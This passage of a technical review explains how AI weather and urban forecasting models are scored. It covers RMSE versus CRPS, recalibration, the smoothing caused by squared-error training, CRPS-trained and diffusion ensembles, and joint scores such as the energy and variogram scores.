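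The AI models kept their advantage in this stricter test. Their recalibrated CRPS was typically about 5% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although the physics-based ensemble did better in dry, high areas. GraphCast, which issues a single forecast, scored about as well overall as FGN, an AI model that issues an ensemble. But FGN was significantly better at longer lead times, so recalibrating a single forecast did not fully make up for the lack of an ensemble. The test was not completely out of sample, because the operational versions of the AI models had been trained on some of the data up to 2022.

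Even with separate data, potential CRPS leaves out errors that users of the raw forecasts would face, which matters for extremes. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models predicted records too rarely and were penalized mostly for misses, while HRES predicted them more often and was penalized mostly for false alarms. HRES tended to do best when the test included only cases where a record occurred, which ignores false alarms. The AI models generally did better on scores that counted both misses and false alarms. The differences came mainly from miscalibration, so recalibrating the models first would hide most of them.

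Recalibration changed some rankings in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which compared a version of GraphCast with HRRR, a high-resolution physics-based model. The ordinary scores are appropriate for choosing a model to use as it is, while the potential scores are more useful to a forecasting centre that will correct the output.

### What recalibration gained on AI weather ensembles

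*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tests a correction that uses only past outcomes on temperature and rainfall forecasts from three ensemble models: GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines AI with a physics-based core.

Conformal prediction adjusts forecast intervals until they contain the intended share of outcomes. In its simplest form, the method adds padding to both ends of a 90% interval. The padding grows by 0.9 of a small step each time an outcome falls outside the interval and shrinks by 0.1 of a step each time one falls inside. One miss offsets nine hits, so if more than one outcome in ten falls outside, the interval widens until the misses drop to that rate. In the long run, this works for any distribution of outcomes within a finite range. Asch and colleagues used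 a version that adjusts the quantile level instead of the width, separately for each place, variable, lead time and interval.

From 2022 to 2024, average coverage almost exactly matched its target at lead times of 1 to 15 days. It came within one percentage point of the target in a matter of days. The spread-error ratio also generally improved, but CRPS barely changed.

The CRPS formula for normal forecasts helps explain this. If the spread is 20% too narrow, a nominal 90% interval covers only 81% of outcomes, yet correcting the spread lowers CRPS by 1.1%. Correcting the spread can therefore make intervals much more reliable without changing how models rank on CRPS, unless their scores are nearly tied.

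The gains were less complete for extremes, which Asch and colleagues defined as outcomes above the 95th percentile for the place and date. The original intervals covered these outcomes less often than ordinary ones. Recalibration improved their coverage for temperature but only marginally for rainfall, since the method guarantees coverage across all days combined, not for any particular kind of day. It also adjusts only the width of the intervals, so it would compensate for a bias by widening the intervals rather than removing the bias.

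## How the training objective pushes the two scores apart

Training often makes a forecast's spread too narrow, though recalibration can repair it afterwards. Most of the first global AI weather models were trained to minimise the squared or absolute error of a single forecast. This lowers RMSE, but it also removes variation that an ensemble needs for a good CRPS. Lang and colleagues note that ensembles built from models trained on squared error tend to have too little spread.

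### Why squared error smooths a forecast

Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the conditional mean, which is the average of the outcomes that could follow from the available information. The training data contain many similar starting conditions that led to different weather, and the single forecast that minimizes squared error across them is the average of those outcomes. That average is usually a plausible value for the temperature at one place, but for a map of rainfall it can be a pattern that never occurs.

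Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of four neighbouring towns, each equally likely, and leave the others dry. The table gives expected scores, averaged over the towns.

| Forecast | RMSE (mm) | CRPS (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in one town picked at random | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 mm in every town | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| No rain anywhere | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| A 25% chance of 20 mm in every town | 8.7 | 3.75 |

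A forecast that places a storm over the wrong town has two errors, a false alarm in that town and a miss where the storm occurred. Lang and colleagues call this the "double penalty" and say it gives models trained on squared error an incentive to smooth their forecasts as lead time grows. The double penalty is why the realistic forecast in the first row has a higher RMSE than a forecast of no rain.

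A forecast of 5 mm everywhere has the lowest possible RMSE, but its CRPS is twice that of the forecast that uses the true probabilities. Training on absolute error would not solve the problem, because the median rainfall in each town is zero and the model would learn to predict no rain anywhere.

### The √2 limit

Smoothing can lower RMSE only so far. If the unpredictable part of the outcome has standard deviation $s$, the conditional mean $m$ has an expected squared error of $s^2$. A realistic forecast adds its own, independent version of the unpredictable part, which raises the expected squared error to $2s^2$. Its RMSE is therefore $\sqrt2$ times that of the mean, or 41% higher, as it is for one random member of a good ensemble. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* credits this result to a 1974 paper by Leith. The gap reaches its full size at long lead times, when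 $m$ has become the climatological mean and $s$ the standard deviation of climatology. It is smaller in the first days because a run started from the best estimate of the current weather stays close to the mean of the possible outcomes.

Partial smoothing gives part of the gain. The table below shows the effect of shrinking every member's distance from the ensemble mean by the same factor, starting from a large, calibrated ensemble with normal errors and $s=1$.

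| Spread kept | RMSE of one member | RMSE of the ensemble mean | CRPS of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.564 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.574 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.610 |
| 25% | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.681 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.798 |

Removing half the spread lowers the RMSE of a single member by 21% but raises the CRPS of the ensemble by 8%. The RMSE of the ensemble mean doesn't change, because reducing the spread adds no information about the outcome. A developer who tests only single runs would see the RMSE improve with each row down the table.

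Developers of physics-based models, by contrast, usually look for numerical methods that smooth the flow as little as possible, because their ensembles tend to have too little spread. They also check that simulated storms have realistic wind and rain.

### A test with forecasts started at different times

*A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, a January 2024 paper by a team mostly from NVIDIA, tested how far smoothing had affected the leading models. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each issue a single forecast, so the team first needed a fair way to turn them into ensembles. Weather centres usually make an ensemble by slightly changing the starting conditions, but they tune those changes to one model. Data volume was also an obstacle, because one member of an operational ensemble takes up about 70 GB for a single variable over 600 start times.

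The team instead used lagged ensembles, which Hoffman and Kalnay introduced in 1983. Each ensemble consisted of nine forecasts for the same moment, started at 12-hour intervals from two days before the nominal start time to two days after it. At a nominal lead time of five days, the members' actual lead times therefore ranged from three to seven days. A forecasting centre could not use such an ensemble, because some members would have to start in the future, but the method applies to every model in the same way and needs no tuning.

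To check the method, the team built a lagged ensemble from ECMWF's HRES model and compared its scores with those of ECMWF's operational ensemble. At a lead time of five days, the two ensembles' CRPS values for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level had a correlation of 0.82 across start dates. The lagged ensemble scored better on average, as expected, because some of its members had shorter lead times.

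The main comparison covered forecasts started between January and October 2018. Both AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, had lower RMSE than HRES on single runs, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The three models had almost the same CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE, though Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for 500 hPa height at many lead times. GraphCast's ensemble had less spread than the others for the same ensemble-mean error.

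The difference in training may explain this. GraphCast's developers trained it on squared error over 12 six-hour steps, feeding each forecast back in as the next input. At the last step, three days ahead, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is smooth because it leaves out detail that can't be predicted that far ahead. GraphCast uses the same network for every step, so the smoothing also affects earlier steps. Pangu-Weather's developers trained a separate network for each step length, using absolute error over a single step.

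GraphCast and Pangu-Weather differ in many other ways, so the team tested the explanation on a single model, NVIDIA's SFNO. They first trained it to forecast one six-hour step, then trained it further over 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps. With each extension, the single-run RMSE for temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, fell substantially, until it approached that of HRES. CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE improved much less, while the spread of the lagged ensemble dropped steadily. Most of the drop in single-run RMSE therefore came from smoothing, although the small gains in the other two scores suggest that the longer training also improved the model's skill somewhat.

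Spread depended on compression as well as training length. SFNO compresses its input to a coarser grid before processing it, and versions with less compression had more spread. These versions did not forecast significantly better, and the one with no compression took 89 hours to train instead of about seven.

Members of a lagged ensemble have different lead times, so they are not interchangeable, and even a perfect lagged ensemble need not have a spread-error ratio of 1. The team therefore used the HRES ensemble as the reference and avoided calling any of these ensembles overconfident.

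The near tie is hard to reconcile with the potential CRPS results of Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, in which GraphCast clearly outperformed the same two rivals. Those tests used different variables and another year, but smoothing may also explain some of the difference. Potential CRPS is based on a single run, and recalibration cannot separate the predictable part of a realistic run from its random details. A smoothed run omits most of those details. If the predictable part accounts for half the variance and all variables are jointly normal, a realistic run has a potential CRPS 22% higher than that of the conditional mean. Averaging nine lagged runs removes much of the random detail from every model's forecast. GraphCast's lead on potential CRPS may therefore still be partly due to its training on squared error.

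### Training on CRPS

ECMWF took a different approach with AIFS-CRPS, released in December 2024. During training, the network produces a small ensemble, and each member receives its own random noise as an extra input. The loss is an almost fair CRPS, calculated from all the members together.

A two-member example shows why training on the fair CRPS preserves variation between forecasts. If both members forecast the conditional mean, they are identical, and with normal errors of standard deviation $s$ their expected loss is the mean absolute error, $0.80s$. If they are independent realistic forecasts, each misses the outcome by more, $1.13s$ on average. But they also differ from each other by $1.13s$ on average, and the fair CRPS subtracts half of this distance, so the expected loss falls to $0.56s$. The network therefore minimizes its expected loss by turning the noise into realistic differences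 between forecasts.

Lang and colleagues trained AIFS-CRPS over as many as 12 six-hour steps, slightly more than the longest SFNO training, yet its members kept about as much fine detail in a ten-day wind forecast as they had on the first day. An earlier version of AIFS trained on squared error lost much of its detail. Training over many steps therefore causes smoothing in combination with squared error, but not by itself.

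Early tests showed the opposite fault. Small-scale variation grew with lead time, until contour lines on 500 hPa maps looked wiggly after 300 hours. CRPS is calculated separately at each location, so training on it did little to keep neighbouring values consistent. Lang and colleagues largely fixed this by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding each predicted change.

They then compared 50-member AIFS-CRPS forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. The ranking of the two systems was mostly the same on RMSE and CRPS. For most upper-air variables, AIFS-CRPS had lower ensemble-mean RMSE and lower CRPS, typically by 5–20%. It often did worse at and above the 100 hPa level.

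The CRPS-trained ensemble's spread was still imperfect. Outside the tropics, it was larger than the error of the ensemble mean for a range of variables. In the tropics, both the spread and the error were much smaller than those of the physics-based ensemble. For total rainfall, the high-resolution version beat the physics-based ensemble for about eight days and then fell behind, which Lang and colleagues attribute to its smaller spread. A network trained on CRPS scores best on its training data when its spread is suitable, but it may not learn that spread equally well for every variable and lead time.

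### Diffusion models

Diffusion models such as GenCast also don't output the conditional mean, even though they are usually trained on squared error. Training adds random noise to real outcomes and teaches the network to estimate that noise, given the recent past. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. At first, the network's estimate is an average over many possible outcomes. As the noise decreases, fewer outcomes remain compatible with the partly cleaned field, and the forecast settles on one that depends on the starting noise.

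This produces realistic members, but the objective does not directly compare the spread of the finished forecasts with their errors. One example is HRRRCast, a diffusion model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that forecasts weather over the contiguous United States on a 3 km grid. NOAA has run it in near real time for almost a year. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a separate model trained on CRPS. The CRPS-trained model produced two members at a time during training and used an almost fair score, as AIFS-CRPS did.

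In a comparison of two ten-member ensembles, the diffusion ensemble had too little spread for many variables and lead times. The CRPS-trained ensemble had a spread-error ratio closer to 1 for most variables, but it also had too little spread for rainfall and radar reflectivity, the strength of the echo from rain and hail. The comparison covers only the spread-error ratio, not RMSE or CRPS, so it doesn't establish which model makes better forecasts overall.

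The ensemble's narrow spread may come partly from how HRRRCast makes its members. They all start from the same analysis of the current weather, so the ensemble omits uncertainty about the starting conditions. To add variety, the developers shift the timing of the global forecast that HRRRCast takes as input, but only after the first 12 hours. Carpenter and colleagues kept the diffusion model despite its narrow spread because its storms were sharper and more coherent.

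HRRRCast's developers also had to counteract squared error's bias towards common, mild weather. More than 90% of their training samples contained only weak rain or radar echoes, so they gave the rarest and most intense values up to three times the usual weight in the loss. In the four-town example, tripling the weight of the 20 mm outcome would raise the best single forecast for every town from 5 to 10 mm, and its RMSE from 8.7 to 10 mm. The weighting improved HRRRCast's forecasts of strong echoes and heavy rain. A cap of five times the usual weight made the distribution of radar echoes less realistic, and one weighting formula with no cap led to forecasts of impossibly intense storms.

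### HRRRCast against operational forecasts in 2026

NOAA's recent tests of HRRRCast show how the two scores behave for systems that forecasters use now. The most direct test compares HRRRCast with HREF, an operational ensemble that combines several physics-based models, on three-hour rainfall from late July to early October 2026.

| | HRRRCast | HREF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSE | 1.627 | 1.787 |
| CRPS | lower | higher |
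| Spread compared with RMSE | far too small | too large |
| Bias | too dry | too wet |

HRRRCast had a lower RMSE than HREF at every lead time they share, by 9% on average, and also scored better on CRPS. The two scores could have disagreed. If errors were normally distributed, a forecast with a 9% lower RMSE would score worse on CRPS than a rival with the right spread if its own spread were less than about 0.46 times its error. Rainfall is far from normally distributed, so this threshold is only a rough guide. HREF's spread was also too large, which helped HRRRCast in the CRPS comparison.

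Which forecast scored better depended on the amount of rain. HREF had slightly better Brier scores for at least 0.6 mm of rain 12 to 18 hours ahead. HRRRCast was better for at least 25 mm at every shared lead time. When HREF gave its highest probabilities of such heavy rain, the rain occurred only about 16% of the time, compared with about 39% for HRRRCast. HREF's probabilities were more reliable for light and moderate rain.

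Carpenter and colleagues also compared HRRRCast with HRRR, the operational physics-based model whose analyses it was trained on. Over seven months, HRRRCast's ensemble mean had a lower RMSE than HRRR for humidity, dew point and wind speed near the ground. This comparison favours HRRRCast because HRRR issues a single run. By the $\sqrt2$ result, an ensemble mean can have an RMSE up to 29% lower than a single run even if the model behind it is no better at simulating the weather. A fairer test compared one HRRRCast member with HRRR, and the member was competitive on most of the variables checked against HRRR's own analyses. The ensemble mean was the best of the three on nearly all of these variables.

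They still expect a version trained directly on squared error to have a lower RMSE than the diffusion ensemble's mean, as happened with the previous HRRRCast. A team that needs only the most accurate single number may therefore have little reason to train a generative model.

### Traffic, air quality and crowds

The same trade-off appears in urban forecasting. In *DiffSTG*, Wen and colleagues compared their diffusion model with four networks that produce only a single forecast. At least two of these had a lower RMSE than DiffSTG on each dataset. The RMSE gap between DiffSTG and the best of them was 6% for air quality in Beijing, 9% for traffic flow and 15% for air quality in Guangzhou.

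Wen and colleagues suggest that the diffusion objective may learn an inaccurate distribution when data are scarce. Sampling noise is another likely cause. With eight samples, it would raise a calibrated model's RMSE by 6%, enough to account for the whole gap in Beijing but not the other two gaps.

RMSE and CRPS mostly ranked the six probabilistic models in the same order. DiffSTG came first on both scores on all three datasets. Of the 45 pairs of models (15 per dataset), 38 were in the same order on both scores, three tied on CRPS after rounding, and four were in opposite orders. In one of those four, from Guangzhou, DeepAR, a network that issues normal distributions, had a slightly higher RMSE than MC Dropout (17.45 against 17.07) but a lower CRPS (0.23 against 0.25).

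*Collaborative Deterministic-Diffusion Model for Probabilistic Urban Spatiotemporal Prediction* (Sheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CoST, a model trained in two stages with separate objectives. The first stage trains a network on squared error to forecast the mean. The second freezes that network and trains a diffusion model on the remaining errors, so the diffusion model doesn't have to learn regular patterns such as the rush hour. Each forecast is the mean plus a sampled error. Removing the mean network made CRPS clearly worse on two crowd-flow datasets.

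The paper gives both scores for eight tests, four with forecasts of 12 steps and four with 64. CoST had the lowest RMSE and the lowest or joint lowest CRPS in five of them. On taxi flows in Beijing, RMSE and CRPS ranked all seven models identically. Over the eight tests, the two scores put 21 of 144 pairs of models in opposite orders. These are some of the reversals (the CRPS values are on a different scale from RMSE):

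| Test | Lower RMSE | Lower CRPS | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network traffic, 12 steps | TimeGrad | DiffSTG | 0.053 and 0.103 | 0.489 and 0.303 |
| Bicycle trips, 12 steps | Dyffusion | NPDiff | 1.37 and 1.90 | 0.573 and 0.442 |
| Crowd flow in Beijing, 64 steps | NPDiff | CSDI | 3.28 and 3.64 | 0.288 and 0.229 |
| Crowd flow, second dataset, 64 steps | TimeGrad | CoST | 7.40 and 11.2 | 0.237 and 0.235 |

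For crowd flow in Beijing, the mean forecast of the diffusion model NPDiff had a 10% lower RMSE than that of CSDI, another diffusion model. But NPDiff's CRPS was 26% higher because its forecast distribution was much worse calibrated. Sheng and colleagues checked calibration with a ten-bar histogram of where outcomes fell in the forecast distribution. Each bar would ideally hold 10% of outcomes, but the bars were off by an average of 11 percentage points for NPDiff and 4 for CSDI.

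TimeGrad's reversals are harder to trust. This recursive model is involved in 10 of the 21 reversals and has the better RMSE in nine of them. On bicycle trips, it had the lowest RMSE of seven models but the second-highest MAE. Its RMSE was only 1.27 times its MAE, compared with 5.2 times for CSDI and 3.6 times for CoST on the same outcomes. TimeGrad's ratio was also unusually low on most of the other datasets. Its errors may be more even in size, but the same pattern would appear if its RMSE had been averaged differently. Without TimeGrad, the two scores disagree on 11 of the remaining 100 pairs.

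These counts cover only the models in the two papers, and many of the gaps are small enough that another training run could change them. Even so, RMSE predicted the CRPS ranking fairly well in these tests. It was least reliable for models with similar RMSE and for poorly calibrated ones such as NPDiff.

### Forecasters trained on neither score

General-purpose language models can also forecast time series, although their developers did not train them on RMSE or CRPS. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams et al., 2026) tests such models on 279 tasks in which useful background information is scattered among misleading documents. An AI agent searches the documents and passes its findings to a forecaster, which produces 25 possible futures. The paper defines one ranking by the RMSE of the average future and another by CRPS, with both scores divided by the average size of the outcomes.

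The main comparison uses CRPS. Google's Gemini scored 0.341 with no background information and 0.253 with the correct information. With the findings of one search agent, Bench2Future, its score worsened to 0.649. An RMSE for the same forecasts would help show whether the misleading findings shifted the centre of the forecasts or made them too confident.

Tang and colleagues rank the forecasters on each task and then average the ranks, which gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. A forecaster that is slightly better on most tasks and very poor on a few can therefore have the best average rank on CRPS without having the lowest average CRPS. Tang and colleagues also cap each task's score at 5 before averaging, which reduces the effect of a few extreme failures on the average score.

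## What scores taken one place and one time at a time miss

CRPS scores one quantity at a time, such as the speed at one sensor an hour ahead. Papers usually average it over all places and lead times. But many users need several values together. A flood forecaster needs the total rain over a river basin, and a battery operator needs to know whether a lull in the wind will last one hour or four. An ensemble can have the best possible CRPS at every place and lead time and still forecast these combinations badly.

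### Shuffling the members

In *FourCastNet 3*, a paper on a global weather model from NVIDIA, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) consider a perfect ensemble whose members are shuffled at random, separately at each location. Member 1 might then get its Paris temperature from member 7 and its Versailles temperature from member 30. Each location keeps the same set of values, so its CRPS, ensemble mean, spread and rank histogram don't change. But each member now combines values from unrelated forecasts into a map that could never occur.

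In the earlier four-town example, a storm drops 20 mm of rain on exactly one town. Every member of a perfect ensemble also has one storm. After shuffling, about 32% of members have no storm, 42% have one and 26% have two or more. Each town still has a 25% chance of rain and a CRPS of 3.75 mm. The total over the four towns is always 20 mm in reality, but it ranges from 0 to 80 mm across the shuffled members.

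### The same fault in time

Suppose a forecast of traffic speed covers four lead times, and the observed speed differs from the mean forecast by the same amount at all four. That amount varies from one forecast to the next, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The ensemble has the right distribution at each lead time, but each member's four values are independent of one another.

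The variance of a total is the sum of the four variances and the 12 covariances between different lead times. In reality all 16 terms equal 1, so the total has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. In the ensemble the covariances are zero, which leaves a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Quantity | True standard deviation | Ensemble's standard deviation | Best possible CRPS | Ensemble's CRPS |
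|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at one lead time | 1 | 1 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Total of all four | 4 | 2 | 2.26 | 2.44 |
| Change from one lead time to the next | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.33 |

The ensemble's 80% interval for the total contains only 48% of outcomes. The ensemble also overestimates the chance that at least one of the four values exceeds the 90% quantile, giving 34%. The true chance is 10% because the four values rise and fall together.

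Direct forecasts are prone to this problem because nothing ties one lead time to the next. *STIPP* includes a version of its Alpine weather model that forecasts each hour separately. That version's CRPS for temperature was only 3% higher than that of the version that forecasts all 42 hours together (0.78 against 0.76), but its forecasts fluctuated too much from hour to hour. A list of quantiles for each lead time is even more limited, since it gives no distribution for the total.

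### Proper, but not strictly proper

The averaged CRPS is still a proper score, because each term depends only on the distribution at one place and time, and the honest forecast minimises the expected value of every term. But it is not strictly proper for the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values. All joint distributions with the same marginals (the distributions of the individual values) get the same average CRPS, so reporting the true dependence between values neither improves nor worsens the score.

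### The energy score

The energy score extends CRPS to a whole set of values. Let $y$ be the list of outcomes, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent members, each a complete list. Then

$$\text{ES}=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. With a single value, this is CRPS. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so only the true joint distribution gets the best expected score. In the four-step example, the honest forecast has an expected energy score of 1.13, and the independent draws have 1.25, or 11% more.

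Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013 that the energy score did not distinguish well between dependence structures. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated their simulation with pairs of normally distributed values. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by only about 5%, and the average CRPS was unaffected by the error.

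Ziel and Berk argue against relying on the percentage difference between scores, because a small difference can still be statistically clear. They used the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference between two forecasters' scores with its sampling error. Over 512 forecasts of two uncorrelated values, the energy score gave a test statistic of about 4 or more once the forecast correlation reached 0.4, and a value of 2 is usually enough to call a difference significant. By direct calculation, a correlation of 0.4 would raise the expected energy score by only about 0.5%.

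This answers Pinson and Tastu for forecasts that differ only in their correlation. But real models also differ in local accuracy, and those differences could easily hide an effect of 0.5%. Ziel and Berk also used 16,384 draws for each forecast, far more than most ensembles have. The energy score's sensitivity is more doubtful for a map with thousands of points, as *STIPP* cautions. Large values dominate the distance used in the score, so variables in different units need rescaling first.

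### The variogram score

The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill introduced in 2015, looks directly at differences between pairs of values:

$$\text{VS}=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

The power $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1, and the weights $w_{ij}$ set how much each pair counts. In the four-step example, the real differences are all zero, so the honest forecast scores zero, while the independent draws score 15.3 with $p=1$ and equal weights. In Ziel and Berk's test with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, the variogram score rose by about 25%, five times as much as the energy score.

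However, the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding 10 mph to every forecast speed leaves all the differences unchanged, so the score does not reflect the bias. It is also noisy for weakly correlated values, so *STIPP* computes it only over small groups of neighbouring stations. It is best used alongside CRPS, which is sensitive to the bias.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses the forecast's means and covariances, rose by about 175% in the same test. It suits normal distributions especially well, but estimating it from an ensemble requires more ensemble members than forecast values, which rules it out for large maps.

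### Pooled areas and summed series

Another approach is to reduce each ensemble member and the outcome to a single number that matters to users, and then compute an ordinary CRPS. Average pooling uses the mean over an area, and max pooling uses the highest value. The number can also be a sum over lead times or sensors. Each of these scores depends on how the original values vary together.

Scoring a combination of values, such as their total, detects only errors that affect that combination. In the four-step example, the normal forecast of the total has half the spread it should, which raises its CRPS by only 8%. The fault is much clearer in the change between neighbouring lead times, where the CRPS should be zero. An analyst who does not know what kind of error to expect should therefore check several combinations.

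*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) shows that, on real data, a dummy model whose forecasts look like random noise can get a better CRPS of the sum than a state-of-the-art model. The score does not reflect performance on the individual series, and how well it separates good models from bad ones depends on the statistical properties of the data.

Suppose two parallel roads together carry about 1,000 vehicles an hour, with a split that depends on roadworks. A dummy model could split the traffic at random while keeping the total well calibrated, and its CRPS for the total would be the best possible. A model that forecast the split accurately but got the spread of the total slightly wrong would score worse. Reporting the CRPS for each road as well would show that the dummy model forecasts the split badly.

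### A method that passed only the local test

*EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of models that had good local scores but produced bad maps. The models were built for downscaling, which means producing detailed regional weather maps from a coarse global climate simulation. They produced daily maps of Central Europe on a 128 by 128 grid, and the outcomes came from detailed regional climate simulations.

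EasyUQ, one of the methods compared, starts with a neural network that gives a single value at each point. It then uses isotonic distributional regression to turn each value into a distribution, separately at every point. The other methods were EnScale itself, which trains on the energy score; a diffusion model (CorrDiff-s); a generative adversarial network (GAN); and "analogues", which reuses maps from five similar days.

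These are the results for temperature. Patch maxima are the highest temperatures in blocks of 10 by 10 points. Spectral distance, in decibels, compares power spectra, which show how much of a map's variation occurs at each wavelength. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | CRPS (°C) | Energy score | CRPS of patch maxima (°C) | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff-s | 1.09 | 159.4 | 1.06 | 1.0 |
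| EnScale | 1.20 | 170.5 | 1.19 | 1.3 |
| EasyUQ | 1.22 | 182.2 | 2.25 | 6.2 |
| GAN | 1.48 | 223.4 | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| Single-valued network | 1.54 | 245.5 | 1.51 | 0.9 |
| Analogues | 1.67 | 241.5 | 1.63 | 1.3 |

EasyUQ's local CRPS was within 2% of EnScale's, but its CRPS for patch maxima was 89% higher, and worse even than that of the single-valued network it was built on. EasyUQ does badly on maxima because it doesn't account for the links between neighbouring points, while real temperatures in a small area rise and fall together. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a patch of unrelated values nearly always contains a spuriously hot point.

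The energy score barely reflected this. EasyUQ's was only 7% higher than EnScale's for temperature and 3% higher for rainfall. EasyUQ also had a better energy score than the GAN on all four variables tested, even though its CRPS for patch maxima was 60% to 167% higher. Schillinger and colleagues note that the energy score is more sensitive to some kinds of error than others, and that in practice it can rank a sharper forecast above a better calibrated one.

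A realistic spectrum doesn't guarantee a good probabilistic forecast either. The analogues had the worst local CRPS for temperature, but their maps had the right texture because they were copies of earlier simulated days. The single-valued network had the best spectral distance for temperature, although it gave no estimate of uncertainty. For rainfall, its maps were far too smooth and its spectral distance was the worst of all the methods (10.1).

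### Sharing noise across the map

Developers of weather models have tried several ways to get realistic maps from training on CRPS. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, keeps the ordinary loss, which scores each location separately, but restricts the randomness. Each ensemble member receives only 32 random numbers at each time step (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). The network uses the same 32 numbers everywhere on the globe to produce about 87 million output values, so it can't easily vary neighbouring places independently.

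FGN had a better average CRPS than GenCast, whose training targets the joint distribution directly. The improvement was 6.5% at individual locations, 8.7% for averages over areas, and 7.5% for maxima over areas. If FGN's ensemble members had been inconsistent from place to place, its scores for averages and maxima should have been worse. Its power spectra mostly matched those of real weather out to 15 days, but some variables had artefacts at wavelengths near 100 km, and some humidity maps had a faint honeycomb pattern.

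Alet and colleagues stress that training on individual locations does not guarantee this result. A separate model for each location could have a perfect CRPS and no spatial structure at all. They speculate that with only 32 random numbers, the easiest way for the network to get every location right is to learn how the locations depend on each other. They also suspect that 32 may be slightly too few, which could explain the artefacts.

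*STIPP* is a counterexample. It also uses 32 shared random numbers, but when its developers trained it on CRPS, its 42-hour forecasts varied too little from hour to hour. In one rainfall forecast for Zermatt, the members looked like stacked quantile curves instead of possible sequences of weather. The *STIPP* paper suggests that recursive models such as FGN avoid this because they build each step from the last, whereas STIPP produces all the hours together.

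Training the same model on the energy score of each 42-hour series helped somewhat. CRPS changed by no more than 0.01 for all four variables. The energy score across stations fell by about 1% for temperature and 4% for rainfall, and the variogram score for wind fell by 6%. The forecasts' power spectra over time moved closer to those of the observations, but the forecasts still had too little rapid variation, especially in wind and rainfall.

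### Scoring wavelengths as well as locations

FourCastNet 3 adds a second, spectral term to the training loss, which splits each map into waves of different lengths and scores each wave's coefficient with the CRPS. Each coefficient is a weighted sum over the whole map, so its distribution depends on how the locations vary together. In the four-step example, the real series has all its variation in the constant component, which is proportional to the total. The independent draws spread their variation evenly over all the components, so a spectral term would penalise them.

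FourCastNet 3's CRPS was close to GenCast's, and the power of its forecasts at each wavelength stayed within about 20% of the true value 15 days ahead. Bonev and colleagues credit both the loss and the network's design, so this result alone does not show how much the loss contributed.

Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*. They trained the Norwegian model Bris with and without a spectral term, on a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries. Without the term, the forecasts had too much variation at wavelengths below about 10 km, and rain showers broke up into noise. With it, the wind and rainfall spectra were the closest to those of MEPS, the region's physics-based ensemble. An older version trained on squared error was too smooth. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because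 the version without the spectral term also skipped the final training over several time steps.

The full model's CRPS was on average 13% lower than that of MEPS for temperature and 10% lower for pressure, but less than 1% lower for wind and rainfall. Raising the weight of the spectral term from 0.1 to 0.5 made CRPS worse, most of all for temperature. Nordhagen and colleagues warn that too much weight may lead a model to preserve the pattern by copying the starting weather instead of forecasting how it will change.

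A spectral term still scores each coefficient separately, so even the combined loss is not strictly proper for the whole map. It penalizes only the most obvious patchworks.

ECMWF tested a simpler version that needs no wave transform. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score optimisation*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) split each map into a smoothed version and the remaining fine detail, then applied the almost fair CRPS to both. They first illustrated the idea with sine waves of random phase. At any single point, these waves have the same distribution regardless of wavelength, so the ordinary CRPS was the same for every forecast wavelength. A three-scale loss was lowest at the correct wavelength.

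They then trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS, one with the ordinary loss and one with a two-scale loss, and ran eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019. The two versions had nearly identical fair CRPS, but the two-scale version had less spurious fine detail, and its spectra were closer to those of the ERA5 weather analysis. The improvement was clearest for the height of the 500 hPa level, whose contours had looked wiggly in early tests of AIFS-CRPS. Some mismatch remained at the smallest scales, and removing it might require a loss with more than two scales.

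## Why forecast error grows with lead time

A traffic forecast for an hour ahead is usually less accurate than one for five minutes ahead. Part of this growth in error is unavoidable, because a longer lead time allows more crashes, showers and other unpredictable events. A recursive model adds to the growth by using its own predictions as inputs, which carries earlier errors forward. Those predictions may also differ from the real readings in the training data, and models often make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. A better model could reduce only these last two sources of error.

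### Growth that no forecaster can avoid

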